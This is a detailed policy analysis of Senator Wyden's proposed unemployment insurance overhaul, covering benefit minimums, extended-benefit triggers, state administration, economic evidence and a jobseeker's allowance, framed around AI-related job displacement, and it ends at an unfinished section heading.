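Wyden and Bennet released their first overall plan as a discussion draft in April 2021, while the emergency programs were still running. Melhorn (2021), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, described its two parts, one on benefits and one on technology. The technology part came from Wyden's separate Unemployment Insurance Technology Modernization Act, under which the federal government would develop software components that any state could use. This would address the technological weakness that had led to the flat $600 payment.

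In September, Wyden, Bennet and Sherrod Brown of Ohio introduced a narrower version of the plan, designed to fit into Build Back Better, President Biden's social spending package. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Brown Introduce Bill to Provide Down Payment on Unemployment Insurance* (2021) presented it as a first installment. The Senate never passed Build Back Better.

Wyden returned to the full benefits plan in October 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2023) has titles on extended benefits, regular benefits and a jobseeker's allowance, but none on technology. The 2025 bill repeats this structure section by section. When Senator Michael Bennet's office presented the 2025 bill, it quoted his complaint about "a patchwork of outdated state systems", although the bill would mostly give those systems new rules to apply.

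The automatic extra weeks and the jobseeker's allowance in the 2025 bill answer particular failures of 2020. The bill also has a replacement for the $600. During public health emergencies and major disasters, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Michael Bennet's office explains, benefits would rise from 75 to 100 percent of former wages at federal expense. The Congressional Research Service adds that the state's maximum benefit would still apply. If *M* is that maximum, the two formulas are:

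Regular benefit = the smaller of 0.75 × *W* and *M*.

Emergency benefit = the smaller of *W* and *M*.

With a maximum of $900 a week, the emergency increase would raise the benefit of a worker who had earned $800 a week from $600 to $800. Leaving aside an allowance for dependents, nobody would receive more than their former wage. A worker who had earned $1,600 would get $900 with or without the increase, so it would not help people already at the maximum, who include many of the well-paid office workers most exposed to AI. A wave of layoffs caused by software would also probably not count as a disaster. Section 118 of the workers bill keeps a provision with the same title, "emergency enhanced unemployment compensation."

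Many states could not perform this calculation in 2020. Having the rule in permanent law would give them time to prepare, which is an improvement over designing a benefit in a week. Someone would still have to pay for the programming and test it before the emergency.

### The bill with Mike Crapo

In a separate effort, Wyden worked on fraud and access to benefits with Mike Crapo of Idaho, then the senior Republican on the Finance Committee and now its chairman. Their Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act, which Wyden introduced in July 2024, combined demands that the two parties usually make separately.

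To address Republican concerns about stolen money, it extended the time limit for prosecuting pandemic benefit fraud from five years to ten. It also required states to check claims against several databases. The National Directory of New Hires shows whether a claimant has started a job, prison records show whether the claimant is in custody, and the Integrity Data Hub helps states spot suspicious claims, such as those that use one identity in several places. States could already use these sources, but federal law did not require them to.

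The bill let states forgive non-fraudulent overpayments when collecting them would be unjust, and required them to do so for debts established after 2025. It also required state websites to work on phones, use plain language and accept documents electronically. People who could not use the websites could file in person. States had until the end of 2027 to comply.

The proposal offered states little money for this. They could keep up to 5 percent of the ordinary overpayments they recovered and up to 25 percent of the pandemic fraud they recovered, for uses including technology and administration. States with the weakest systems would probably recover the least and so have the least to spend.

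In *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*, the National Employment Law Project welcomed the access standards and the protection against unfair repayment demands but had concerns about other provisions. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 list of unemployment insurance bills does not include a new version.

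Republican bills include parts of it. The House has twice voted to extend the time limit for prosecutions, by 295 to 127 in March 2025 and by voice vote in June 2026. Delay matters because the five-year limit began to run out for the earliest payments in March 2025. The Stop Unemployment Fraud Act, introduced in March 2026, would require data matching and identity checks. It would also let the Labor Department withhold 5 percent of a state's administrative money in some circumstances, which could leave a struggling agency with less to spend on fixing its problems.

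### What states still lack in 2026

The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 gave the Labor Department $2 billion for state unemployment systems, to prevent fraud, widen access and pay benefits on time. In June 2023 Congress took back $1 billion that the department had not yet committed, leaving about $500 million still to award. One-time grants can pay for a new computer system, but a state also needs money every year to maintain it and to employ people who know how it works.

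States' annual administrative funding depends heavily on workload. When unemployment is low, states process fewer claims and receive less, so they shed experienced staff shortly before they might need them. For 2024, the Biden administration proposed updating the formula's assumptions about salaries and the time a claim takes, which would have been the first substantive revision in decades. There were so many appeals in 2022 and 2023 that the Labor Department reduced the rates it paid states for administrative work. Congress provided $3.1 billion for 2024, and the administration asked for $3.4 billion the following year.

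The waiver that let states bring in temporary staff expired in September 2021. A 2023 House bill would have restored it through 2030 but did not become law. If claims surged again, states would again need Congress to act before they could bring in temporary staff this way.

State unemployment agencies' federal funding can also stop altogether, as the government shutdown of autumn 2025 showed. Furloughed federal employees were filing claims as the federal money to process them was running short. Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* reported that states might have to draw on reserves or ask their staff to work without pay, with Maryland and the District of Columbia at particular risk. Andrew Stettner, who had led the Labor Department's modernization office, expected states to "move hell and high water to pay UI benefits on time".

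Most states are now better able to pay benefits than to process a surge of claims. Nineteen jurisdictions owed the federal government $34.1 billion in loans for benefits at the end of the 2020 fiscal year. By mid-2026, only California still had a loan, of $18.7 billion.

Congress has done little about the rest. It enacted one change to unemployment insurance between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, a ban on federal unemployment benefits for people who had earned at least $1 million in the year or so before their claim. The Congressional Budget Office expects the ban to reduce spending by less than $500,000 over a decade.

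The U.S. Senate draft of the workers bill would give states more to do. By January 1, 2028, they would have to change how they measure past work, treat part-time earnings and set weekly benefits. None of the draft's section titles concerns state technology or staffing, which were the subject of half of Wyden's first draft in 2021.

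## National minimum standards for state benefits

Title I of the workers bill would set national minimums for regular unemployment benefits, which federal law now leaves largely to the states. States could still pay more or pay for longer. Benefits would rise almost everywhere, because most states aim to replace half of a worker's former wage and the bill would require three-quarters.

| Subject | Rule now | Rule under the workers bill |
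|---|---|---|
| Weeks of benefits | Each state decides; most pay up to 26 | At least 26 for everyone who qualifies |
| Weekly benefit | Each state decides; most aim for half the former wage | At least 75% of average weekly pay in the worker's best quarter, up to the state's maximum |
| Maximum weekly benefit | Each state decides | At least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage |
| Base period | Usually leaves out the latest completed quarter, but many states count it for people who would not otherwise qualify | Every state must count that quarter for anyone who would not qualify without it |
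| Part-time work | Each state decides | Claimants may look for part-time work and can earn up to a third of their benefit without losing any of it |
| Quitting | Each state decides what counts as good cause | More reasons count as good cause |

The main figures predate the current worry about AI. Wyden and Bennet's first draft, in April 2021, already required 26 weeks of benefits at 75 percent of former wages, as Ulin reported at the time on the labor law blog OnLabor. The October rules on benefit size and length, the base period and part-time work match those in the U.S. Senate text of the 2025 bill, except that the deadline for states has moved from January 1, 2027, to January 1, 2028.

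### The size and length of benefits

Section 101 would stop states from giving fewer weeks of benefits to people with short or uneven work histories. It applies whether a state limits the weeks directly or limits the total benefits a person can draw.

Section 102 sets the weekly amount. The state would take the worker's pay in the best quarter of the base period, *Q*, divide it by 13 weeks, and pay at least 75 percent of the result, up to the state's maximum. For a worker below the maximum, the two sections together guarantee:

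Weekly benefit = 0.75 × *Q* / 13

Total over 26 weeks = 1.5 × *Q*

For someone with steady pay all year, the total is 37.5 percent of a year's wages. Someone who qualified despite working in only one quarter of the base period could draw one and a half times their earnings in that period.

Using the best quarter also favors people whose pay varies. A warehouse worker who earns $1,200 a week in the quarter before Christmas and $600 a week the rest of the year averages $750, but the formula gives $900. Some people can therefore receive more than their average wage, although the state's maximum benefit may reduce the excess.

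Section 103 would require each state's maximum weekly benefit to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The Labor Department would determine that average as of each October 1, and the new maximum would apply to claims that start in the following year. A state that now sets its maximum as a fixed dollar amount would have to raise it as wages grow.

If a state set its maximum benefit at the lowest permitted level, workers who had earned more than about 89 percent of the average wage would get less than 75 percent of their pay, and those who had earned twice the average would get a third. Section 103 therefore matters more than the 75 percent in section 102 for the well-paid office workers most exposed to AI.

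### Who could claim

The usual base period excludes all the pay of a person who starts a first job in July and loses it in mid-November. Many states already recheck such a claim using the four quarters that end in September, and section 105 would require every state to count the latest completed quarter in this way. States would also have to look back at least another year for people who could not work because of illness, or who took unpaid or reduced-pay leave to look after a child or relative.

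The later base period would not always be enough for a worker to qualify. Alabama requires total base-period wages to be at least one and a half times those in the best quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), so nobody there can qualify on a single quarter's pay. The 2025 bill would have removed this obstacle by barring states from rejecting an otherwise eligible person who had earned at least $1,000 in the best quarter and $1,500 over the base period. Section 112 of the workers bill has the same title as that provision, "Minimum level of prior employment."

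Section 104 would let people claim benefits while they look for part-time work, as long as they seek at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less. Someone who used to work 30 hours a week could look for a job with 15 hours a week.

People who find part-time work could also keep part of their benefit. The state would have to ignore earnings up to a third of the weekly benefit, as Alabama already does. Suppose a worker with a weekly benefit of $800 takes a part-time job that pays $500 a week. The state would ignore $267 of the earnings, subtract the other $233 from the benefit and pay $567, giving the worker a total of $1,067 a week.

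But the guarantee covers only people who earn less than their weekly benefit. Someone with an $800 weekly benefit would have about $1,066 in total if their part-time job paid $799, but might have only $800 if it paid $800. States could avoid this drop by paying partial benefits at higher earnings, but the draft does not require it.

On quitting, section 106 of the workers bill keeps the title "Expansion of good cause separations" from the 2025 bill. The 2025 text told the Secretary of Labor to write a national definition of a "compelling reason" to leave a job and listed what it had to include:

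- the illness or disability of a family member
- a spouse's job moving beyond commuting distance
- the worker's own workplace moving beyond commuting distance
- the loss of child care, if the worker could not reasonably arrange a replacement
- an unusual risk to the worker's health or safety
- a reasonable belief that the employer had broken laws on matters such as wages, hours or discrimination

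States could add other reasons. A separate section protected people who left their jobs because of domestic violence, sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The state would have to accept a sworn statement with identification as evidence of the abuse, so a victim would not need a police report.

None of these reasons deals directly with AI. If an employer used software to turn a skilled job into a simpler, lower-paid one and the worker quit, the state would generally have decided under the 2025 text whether the worker had good cause.

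### A worker who earned $1,200 a week

An Alabama worker who earned $1,200 a week all year, or $15,600 a quarter, before being laid off would receive the state's maximum benefit of $275 a week. Alabama's formula, which divides average wages in the two best quarters by 26, would otherwise give $600. Benefits last 14 weeks, or until the worker has drawn one-fourth of base-period wages if that comes sooner. One-fourth of this worker's wages is $15,600, so the 14-week limit applies.

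The workers bill's formula gives $900 a week, again subject to the state's maximum. The new maximum would depend on Alabama's average weekly wage in October 2027. If that average were also $1,200, the state could set its maximum no lower than $800.

| | Alabama now | Workers bill |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit before the maximum | $600 | $900 |
| State maximum | $275 | $800 |
| Weekly benefit | $275 | $800 |
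| Replacement rate | 23% | 67% |
| Weeks | 14 | 26 |
| Total if the worker stays unemployed | $3,850 | $20,800 |

The total would be more than five times as high. Higher payments in the first 14 weeks would account for $7,350 of the extra $16,950, and the 12 added weeks would account for the other $9,600. A worker who found a job after ten weeks would collect $8,000 instead of $2,750.

This worker's benefit rises or falls with the assumed average wage, by $20 for every $30, until the benefit reaches $900 at an average of $1,350.

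The U.S. Senate draft applies the 26-week minimum to weeks of unemployment from January 1, 2028, but the new maximum weekly benefit only to claims that start on or after that date. If Alabama waited until the deadline to comply, someone who claimed in November 2027 would apparently get benefits for longer but stay at $275 a week.

### What a state would lose by refusing

A state could comply early, and each rule would then apply from the day the state changed its own. A state that had not complied by the deadline would risk its federal money for administration and its employers' federal tax credit, worth up to $378 a year per worker. The Secretary of Labor approves a state's law as a whole, so a state that adopted the 26-week rule but not the 75 percent rule could still lose the credit.

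The deadline could be hard to meet for states whose legislatures do not convene every year. In Texas, the 2027 regular session ends around the start of June, and the next one begins in 2029. If Congress passed the bill in the summer of 2027, Texas would need a special session to comply in time. Sections 101 to 104 make no exception for such states.

### The case that states have weakened the program

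The National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) argues for repairing the existing system rather than adding another. It says Congress avoided that harder work in 2020 by creating a patchwork of temporary programs. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, also calls for higher and longer benefits and standard eligibility rules in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*. It warns that eligibility for a separate AI job loss program would be hard to define, and that the program could lapse if Congress failed to renew it. Ordinary benefits avoid the first problem because they cover layoffs whatever the cause.

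There is good evidence that some states provide little support. Before the pandemic, ten states offered fewer than 26 weeks of benefits, Ulin reported, and in 2021 thirteen still paid too little to keep a recipient above the federal poverty line. Equitable Growth notes that during the pandemic, the share of unemployed people who received benefits (the recipiency rate) reached 90 percent in California but only 25 percent in Florida. It attributes the difference to state discretion over benefit requirements.

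Short benefit periods reduce this rate directly. If a state pays for 14 weeks and a worker is unemployed for 28, the worker counts as a recipient for only half that time. But benefit rules probably do not explain the whole gap. The emergency programs used the same federal eligibility rules in both states, so differences in how well the states processed claims, which Title I would do little to address, must have mattered too.

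The record of low and short benefits supports the 26-week minimum and a higher maximum better than it supports the 75 percent replacement rate. States usually aim to replace half of former wages, even where maximums are generous, so the bill would go well beyond reversing cuts. In the Senate Finance Committee (2023) release on an earlier version, Michele Evermore of The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, noted that bipartisan commissions had recommended many of its reforms as far back as 1980 and 1996. Fixing state programs is therefore a less partisan idea than the bill's list of sponsors suggests, but that history does not establish what the replacement rate should be.

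### The objections from employers and states

Opponents say national minimums would raise payroll taxes, override state choices and weaken the incentive to work. An unofficial congress.wiki summary of the 2025 bill's House version lists similar concerns about the burden on states, employers' costs and labor-market behavior.

The tax objection is largely correct, because states pay for regular benefits with taxes on employers. As a rough estimate, suppose that 4 of every 100 workers in Alabama claim benefits in a year, each for 14 weeks, and that each gets $525 a week more than now, like the worker in the example. The extra cost would be $294 a year per worker in the state, before counting any added weeks. This is probably too high for a good year, because many people would gain less than $525, but claims can multiply in a recession.

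Alabama would struggle to raise $294 per worker under its present rules. It taxes only the first $8,000 of each worker's pay, at rates from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, so it would need a rate of about 3.7 percent. If it taxed the first $30,000, a rate of about 1 percent would be enough. Alabama would still have reason to comply, because refusing would cost employers $378 per worker without paying for any benefits.

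Congress could help states by sharing the cost of higher benefits. The April 2021 draft offered federal money to state trust funds to ease the transition, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2021). No section title in the workers bill mentions such money. This omission also strengthens the objection about state control, since the federal government would set the benefit and each state would have to raise the revenue. The bill does allow somewhat for local conditions because it ties the required maximum to each state's wages, so a low-wage state would not have to match Massachusetts in dollars.

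The effect on work is harder to judge. If the worker who had earned $1,200 a week is offered a job at $900, taking it would add $625 a week before taxes with Alabama's present benefit, but only $100 with a benefit of $800. Social Security and Medicare taxes, which apply to wages but not to unemployment benefits, would reduce that $100 by $69. The remaining $31 might not cover commuting costs, so the worker would have a clear reason to keep looking, at least until the benefits were close to running out.

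A longer job search may lead to better pay. A worker who took a job at $1,100 a week instead of $900 would earn $10,400 more a year. But employers' taxes would fund the unemployment benefits whether or not the search succeeded.

The rules on refusing work could limit the delay. States can stop benefits for people who turn down a suitable job, and each state now largely decides which jobs are suitable. If a job at three-quarters of the former wage counts as suitable, the worker cannot refuse it and keep the $800. Section 119 of the workers bill, "Suitable work," is one of the few parts of Title I that Wyden has added since the 2025 bill.

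The pandemic studies found small effects on job-finding even when most recipients were getting more than their former wage, but those benefits were temporary and many businesses were closed. A permanent increase would probably lengthen some claims, especially where benefits rose most. For a worker who had earned $1,200 a week, the weekly benefit would nearly triple in Alabama and rise from $600 to $900 in Massachusetts.

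## Longer benefits when unemployment rises

Many people use up their regular benefits before they find work, even in good times. In the 12 months to July 2026, about 36 percent of recipients did so, according to the Department of Labor (2026), although the average claim lasted 16 weeks. The share rises in a recession, when jobs are harder to find. Extended benefits are meant to cover the longer search, but the current program often starts late, stops early or never starts. Title II of the workers bill would rebuild the program.

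### The present rules

Two measures of unemployment can start extended benefits in a state:

Insured unemployment rate = people claiming regular benefits / jobs covered by unemployment insurance

Total unemployment rate = unemployed people / labor force, averaged over three months

The insured rate is usually much lower than the total rate because it omits new graduates, most people who quit, and those who never apply or have used up their benefits. In mid-July 2026, when the total rate was above 4 percent, people claimed about 1.87 million weeks of benefits, equal to roughly 1.2 percent of covered jobs.

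The Congressional Research Service sets out the triggers. Every state must use the first one in the table and may adopt the others.

| Measure | Level | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks in the past two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the past two years | Up to 13 |
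| Total rate (optional) | 8% | At least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the past two years | Up to 20 |

The weeks from each step are not added together, so no one can get more than 20 weeks of extended benefits. Many would get less, because a worker's basic extended benefits cannot exceed half of their regular benefits. An Alabama worker with 14 weeks of regular benefits would get seven more.

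Claimants must also meet stricter rules than those for regular benefits. They need the equivalent of 20 weeks of full-time covered work in their base period, and they must accept any job within their capabilities. The federal government and the state each pay half the cost.

### Late starts and early stops

The insured rate can fall while a recession is getting worse because it doesn't count people who have used up their regular benefits, the same people who need extra weeks. Suppose a state has 1 million covered jobs and 60,000 people on regular benefits, an insured rate of 6 percent. If 15,000 of them use up their benefits without finding work and no new claimants replace them, the rate drops to 4.5 percent, below the mandatory trigger.

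A trigger based on claims also does not count unemployed people who never file one. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026, and that in a 2022 government survey, almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits.

The total rate avoids these faults, but comparing it with earlier years can end extended benefits while unemployment is still high. If a state's unemployment rate rises from 5 to 9 percent and stays there, the state passes the test for two years. In the third year, both earlier rates are 9 percent, so extended benefits end unless the rate reaches 9.9 percent. When this problem arose after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two.

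When a state's extended benefit period ends, the extended payments stop for everyone, including people who have just started receiving them. The state then has to wait 13 weeks before it can start another period.

Cost also discourages states from adopting the optional triggers. When Congress temporarily paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 jurisdictions, including California, New York and Texas, used more responsive triggers, but only while the federal money lasted. This is good evidence that full federal funding would lead states to adopt such triggers.

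Congress has filled the gaps with nine emergency programs since 1958. The next table shows when each of the last four recessions began, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the month an emergency extension became law. The last column applies a test from the 2025 bill to current Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which is whether the three-month average national unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the preceding 12 months.

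| Recession began | Emergency extension became law | Test first met |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | November 1991 | October 1990 |
| March 2001 | March 2002 | June 2001 |
| December 2007 | June 2008 | February 2008 |
| February 2020 | March 2020 | April 2020 |

An automatic rule would have been faster in three of the four cases, by more than a year in the first. It would also have spared workers the uncertainty over renewals. The emergency program ran from July 2008 to December 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. It lapsed for seven weeks in the summer of 2010, when unemployment was above 9 percent, because Congress could not agree to extend it. When the program ended in 2013, about 1.3 million people lost their benefits at once.

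### The steps in Wyden's bills

The U.S. Senate draft of October has the same ten section titles on extended benefits as the 2025 bill, starting with "Full Federal funding of extended unemployment compensation." The 2025 text gives this schedule, based on the three-month average of the total unemployment rate:

| Unemployment rate in the 2025 bill | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
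| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

Press accounts of the October draft give a lower total than the 2025 bill. CBS News reported that the draft would double benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, and Blake put the 52 weeks at an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent. At that rate, the 2025 bill adds 52 weeks to regular benefits, for a total of 78. Either Wyden has halved the extra weeks, or the reports left out the regular ones. The second explanation seems more likely, since the new bill "builds on and expands" the old one, according to the Senate Finance Committee release. But the lower steps in the table come from the 2025 bill, and Wyden may have changed them too.

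Under the 2025 bill, each step would begin when either the state or the national unemployment rate reached the threshold. If the national rate reached 5.5 percent, workers in every state would get 13 more weeks of benefits, even where unemployment was 3 percent. If only Nevada's rate reached 5.5 percent, only workers there would get the extra weeks. States could not opt out, and the bill would remove the comparison with earlier years.

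A sharp rise in national unemployment would add 13 weeks of benefits in every state, even if the rate was still low. The extra weeks would remain available until the three-month average rate had fallen for at least two months in a row, was below 5.5 percent and was less than 1.5 percentage points above its level at the start. The Senate text of the 2025 bill also adds 13 weeks when the test for a sharp rise and a 5.5 percent trigger are both met, on top of any increase from the higher steps. Read literally, the text allows 65 extra weeks in a severe recession, or 91 in all.

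This test can give false alarms. In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate, as first published, was just over half a percentage point above its recent low, but no recession followed. The rule would have made 13 more weeks of benefits available nationwide with unemployment at 4.3 percent. The cost would have been limited, since only people who had used up their regular benefits could have collected the extra weeks.

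The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits for people who had worked for private businesses, and generally half for former employees of state and local governments and nonprofits. A state would lose the federal money if it used experience rating to charge employers for extended benefits, so a company's tax rate would not depend on how long its former workers received them.

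Several smaller changes in the 2025 bill address the early end of extended benefits. Senator Michael Bennet's office explains that people already on extended benefits could finish them after unemployment fell, and that states would no longer have to wait 13 weeks before restarting the benefits. The insured unemployment rate would count people on extended benefits, so it would not fall merely because they had moved off regular benefits.

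The top step would seldom apply nationally. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment has been 8.5 percent or more in 62 months since January 1980, about one month in nine. Those months fall into three periods: December 1981 to November 1983, March 2009 to December 2011, and April to July 2020. In the other recessions, the rate peaked below 8 percent. The 5.5 percent step matters more, because unemployment has reached that level in or soon after every recession since 1980. National unemployment did not reach the present 6.5 percent trigger after the 2001 recession, when it peaked at 6.3 percent.

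### Whether longer benefits lengthen unemployment

States get extra weeks of benefits when jobs are scarce, so economists cannot isolate the effect of longer benefits just by comparing states with long and short benefits. They need cases in which the length changed for another reason.

In April 2011, Missouri cut regular benefits for new claimants from 26 weeks to 20. The cut also shortened the federal extensions tied to those benefits, so new claimants lost 16 weeks in total. *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) compared people who claimed just before the change with people who claimed just after. For each week of benefits lost, people spent about a quarter of a week less out of work, or about four weeks less over the 16. If adding weeks has an equal and opposite effect, a 13-week extension would keep the average claimant out of work about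 three weeks longer.

In 1996, when the job market was better, New Jersey temporarily offered up to 13 extra weeks of benefits as part of a political bargain over hospital funding. Card and Levine (2000), in *Extended Benefits and the Duration of UI Spells*, found that people left regular benefits about 15 percent more slowly while the program ran. They estimated that a lasting program would add about one week to the average time on regular benefits.

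The effect on total unemployment can differ from these effects on individuals. If one person turns down a job, someone else may take it, and total employment stays the same. The total effect is larger if employers respond by creating fewer jobs.

*The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment* (Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman, 2015) estimates that the end of the emergency program in December 2013 raised employment in 2014 by about 2 million. It compares counties on either side of state borders, because the program's end cut benefits by up to 47 weeks in some states and not at all in others.

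Boone, Dube and colleagues (2021) also compared counties across state borders, in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment*, but found no significant effect. Their most precise estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.32 percentage points in the share of people with jobs, or roughly 800,000 people at the time. The two results are hard to reconcile, which shows how much the answer can depend on the data and statistical model.

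*The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) uses errors in the unemployment figures that determine when extra weeks of benefits start and stop, rather than the border comparison. Suppose two states both have a true unemployment rate of 6.4 percent, but the first estimate for one of them is 6.6. That state passes the 6.5 percent threshold and gets extra weeks by mistake, while the other gets none. Later revisions reveal the error, so economists can compare states with similar job markets but different benefits. The study found that the extensions after 2008 raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

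In *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession*, Rothstein (2011) reached a similar figure with a different method. He used the government's household survey to follow unemployed people in states with different benefit extensions, and estimated that the extra weeks of benefits had raised the unemployment rate in early 2011 by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of the increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up, which raises the unemployment rate without reducing the number of people with jobs.

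Unemployment was about 9 percent in early 2011, and most of this evidence suggests that extended benefits caused only a small part of it. The evidence is less clear on whether the longer search leads to better jobs. *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (Nekoei and Weber, 2017) found that nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about half a percent. *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2016) found slightly lower pay after longer benefits in Germany.

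The American studies are a limited guide to the workers bill because they examined extra weeks of benefits that typically replaced half of former wages or less. The bill would replace up to three-quarters, so each extra week would be worth more and people might have more reason to use it. The risk that they will is greatest where the sharp-rise test adds weeks while jobs are still fairly easy to find.

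### Job losses too narrow to start the extra weeks

All these triggers respond to general unemployment, but AI may eliminate work in some occupations while the rest of the economy grows. Customer service, for example, employs roughly 3 million people. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and were all still unemployed a year later, that would be 600,000 people, or 0.35 percent of a labor force of 172 million. Other things equal, national unemployment would rise from 4.0 to about 4.35 percent. That rate is below the 5.5 percent trigger, and the increase is too small to meet the other test. The former customer service workers would get 26 weeks of benefits, with no extra time to find another occupation.

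About 2.6 million more people would have to be unemployed to raise the unemployment rate from 4.0 to 5.5 percent. The state trigger could help if job losses were concentrated in a state, such as one with many call centers, but people in the same occupation elsewhere would get nothing extra.

Unemployment could also rise too slowly to meet the test for a sharp rise. If it climbed steadily by 0.4 percentage points a year, it would never be half a point above its low of the preceding 12 months. Starting from 4.0 percent, it would take almost four years to reach 5.5 percent. Most people who lost their jobs early in that period would have used up their regular benefits long before then.

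Slower hiring is even harder for the triggers to detect, because graduates who stop looking for work or settle for lesser jobs do not count as unemployed. Even if enough graduates kept looking to trigger extended benefits, only people who had already drawn regular benefits would get the extra weeks.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) projects unemployment between 4.2 and 4.6 percent through 2036. Such projections do not predict the timing of recessions, so they are weak evidence that the 5.5 percent trigger would go unused. They do show that AI could displace many workers over the next decade without triggering extended benefits, if other employers keep hiring. Experts who spoke to a Senate subcommittee in July expected something similar, according to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*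 (2026). They said the biggest change might be in the tasks people do at work rather than mass unemployment.

Wyden could lower the triggers, but this would often extend benefits when most unemployed people could find work quickly. A trigger for each occupation would be better targeted, but the monthly household survey is too small to measure unemployment reliably in most occupations within a single state. The workers bill instead offers up to 26 more weeks of support through Transition Wages, which depend on why a worker lost a job and on retraining rather than on the unemployment rate.

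## An allowance for gig workers and others without coverage

Higher benefits and extra weeks help only people who qualify for benefits, and most unemployed people were not receiving any in 2026. In mid-July, about 1.87 million people were claiming benefits. Unemployment was a little above 4 percent in a labor force of 172 million, so roughly 7 million people were unemployed and about one in four was claiming. The share who received money may differ somewhat, because states reject some claims and some claimants work part-time.

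Some of the other three-quarters have used up their benefits, and many never apply although they might qualify. For those the rules exclude, the workers bill would bring more kinds of workers into regular unemployment insurance and create a jobseeker's allowance for people who still get little or nothing from it. The last column of the table is based on the 2025 bill, whose section titles on these subjects reappear in the October draft.

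| Group | Why regular insurance usually pays nothing | What the 2025 bill offered |
|---|---|---|
| Gig workers and other self-employed people | No employer pays unemployment tax on their earnings | Regular benefits for those who count as employees under a stricter test, the allowance for the rest |
| New graduates | They have little or no covered work behind them | The allowance |
| People returning to work after years of caring for family | Their last wages are too old to count | The allowance |
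| People with very low or irregular pay | They earned less than the state's minimum | Small regular benefits, with the allowance on top |

### Wider coverage under regular insurance

Sections 112 to 114 of the U.S. Senate draft deal with minimum earnings, employee status and student workers. The section on employee status matters most for gig workers. In the 2025 bill, it required every state to use the "ABC test," as Senator Michael Bennet's office explains. Many states already use some version of this test, which treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show all of the following:

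- A: the company does not control how the worker does the job
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business
- C: the worker runs an independent business of the same kind

Ride-hailing companies have the most trouble meeting the condition about their usual business. A state may well decide that their business is transport, although they describe themselves as software companies that connect drivers with passengers. New Jersey uses the test, and in 2022 Uber paid the state $100 million in overdue unemployment and disability contributions and interest for drivers it had treated as contractors. A plumber who finds her own customers would still count as self-employed under any version of the test.

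Many low-paid workers would meet the minimum earnings rule but receive little. Someone who only just met the 2025 bill's minimum of $1,000 in their highest-earning quarter could get as little as $58 a week. The bill would also have covered certain student workers whom current law leaves out.

### How the allowance would work

The jobseeker's allowance is in section 401 of the October draft. The Senate Finance Committee release describes it as a way to ensure "no one falls through the cracks" but gives no weekly amount. The rules below come from the 2025 bill, and Wyden may have changed them.

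| Subject | Rule in the 2025 bill |
|---|---|
| Weekly amount | $250 in 2027, rising with inflation each year after that |
| Duration | Usually 26 weeks, and longer when unemployment is high |
| Other unemployment benefits | Each dollar of benefits reduces the allowance by a dollar |
| Short hours | Half the allowance for people available for less than 20 hours a week |
| Age | At least 19, or 18 for people in foster care; no minimum for those with a high school diploma |
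| Income | No more last year than the most that Social Security taxes ($184,500 in 2026) |
| Funding | The federal government pays the whole cost |
| Administration | States pay the allowance under standards set by the Secretary of Labor |

States would have to offer the allowance to keep their employers' federal tax credit. The start date has probably moved back a year to 2028, like the deadlines for regular benefits.

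For someone available at least 20 hours a week, the allowance works as a minimum payment. If *U* is the person's regular unemployment benefit, or zero for someone with none, then:

Total weekly payment = the larger of *U* and $250.

A worker with a regular benefit of $58 would get another $192 from the federal government, for a total of $250. That is more than Mississippi's maximum regular benefit of $235 in 2024, but only a little more than half the national average benefit.

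A flat minimum can pay some people more than they used to earn. A shop assistant who earned $200 a week and is now looking for full-time work would get a regular benefit of $150 and an allowance of $100, for a total of $250. If she wanted only 16 hours a week, her allowance would start from $125. That is less than her regular benefit, so she would get nothing extra.

Recipients would have to look for work, much as people on regular benefits do. The Senate text of the 2025 bill required them to register for employment services, contact as many employers as the Secretary of Labor's standards required, and keep a record to show the state on request. They would lose the allowance if they refused suitable work. Self-employed people could instead work on restarting their business, for example by taking approved training or business counseling. Parents could limit their search to hours when they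 were not looking after a child.

The income limit would exclude few people, and the 2025 text waived it for some of them. Someone whose income last year was too high could still claim if, in the past six months, they had divorced or separated, or another member of the household had died or lost a job. The waiver makes sense for a homemaker who filed taxes jointly with a well-paid spouse and suddenly has to find work.

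### A driver who loses her income

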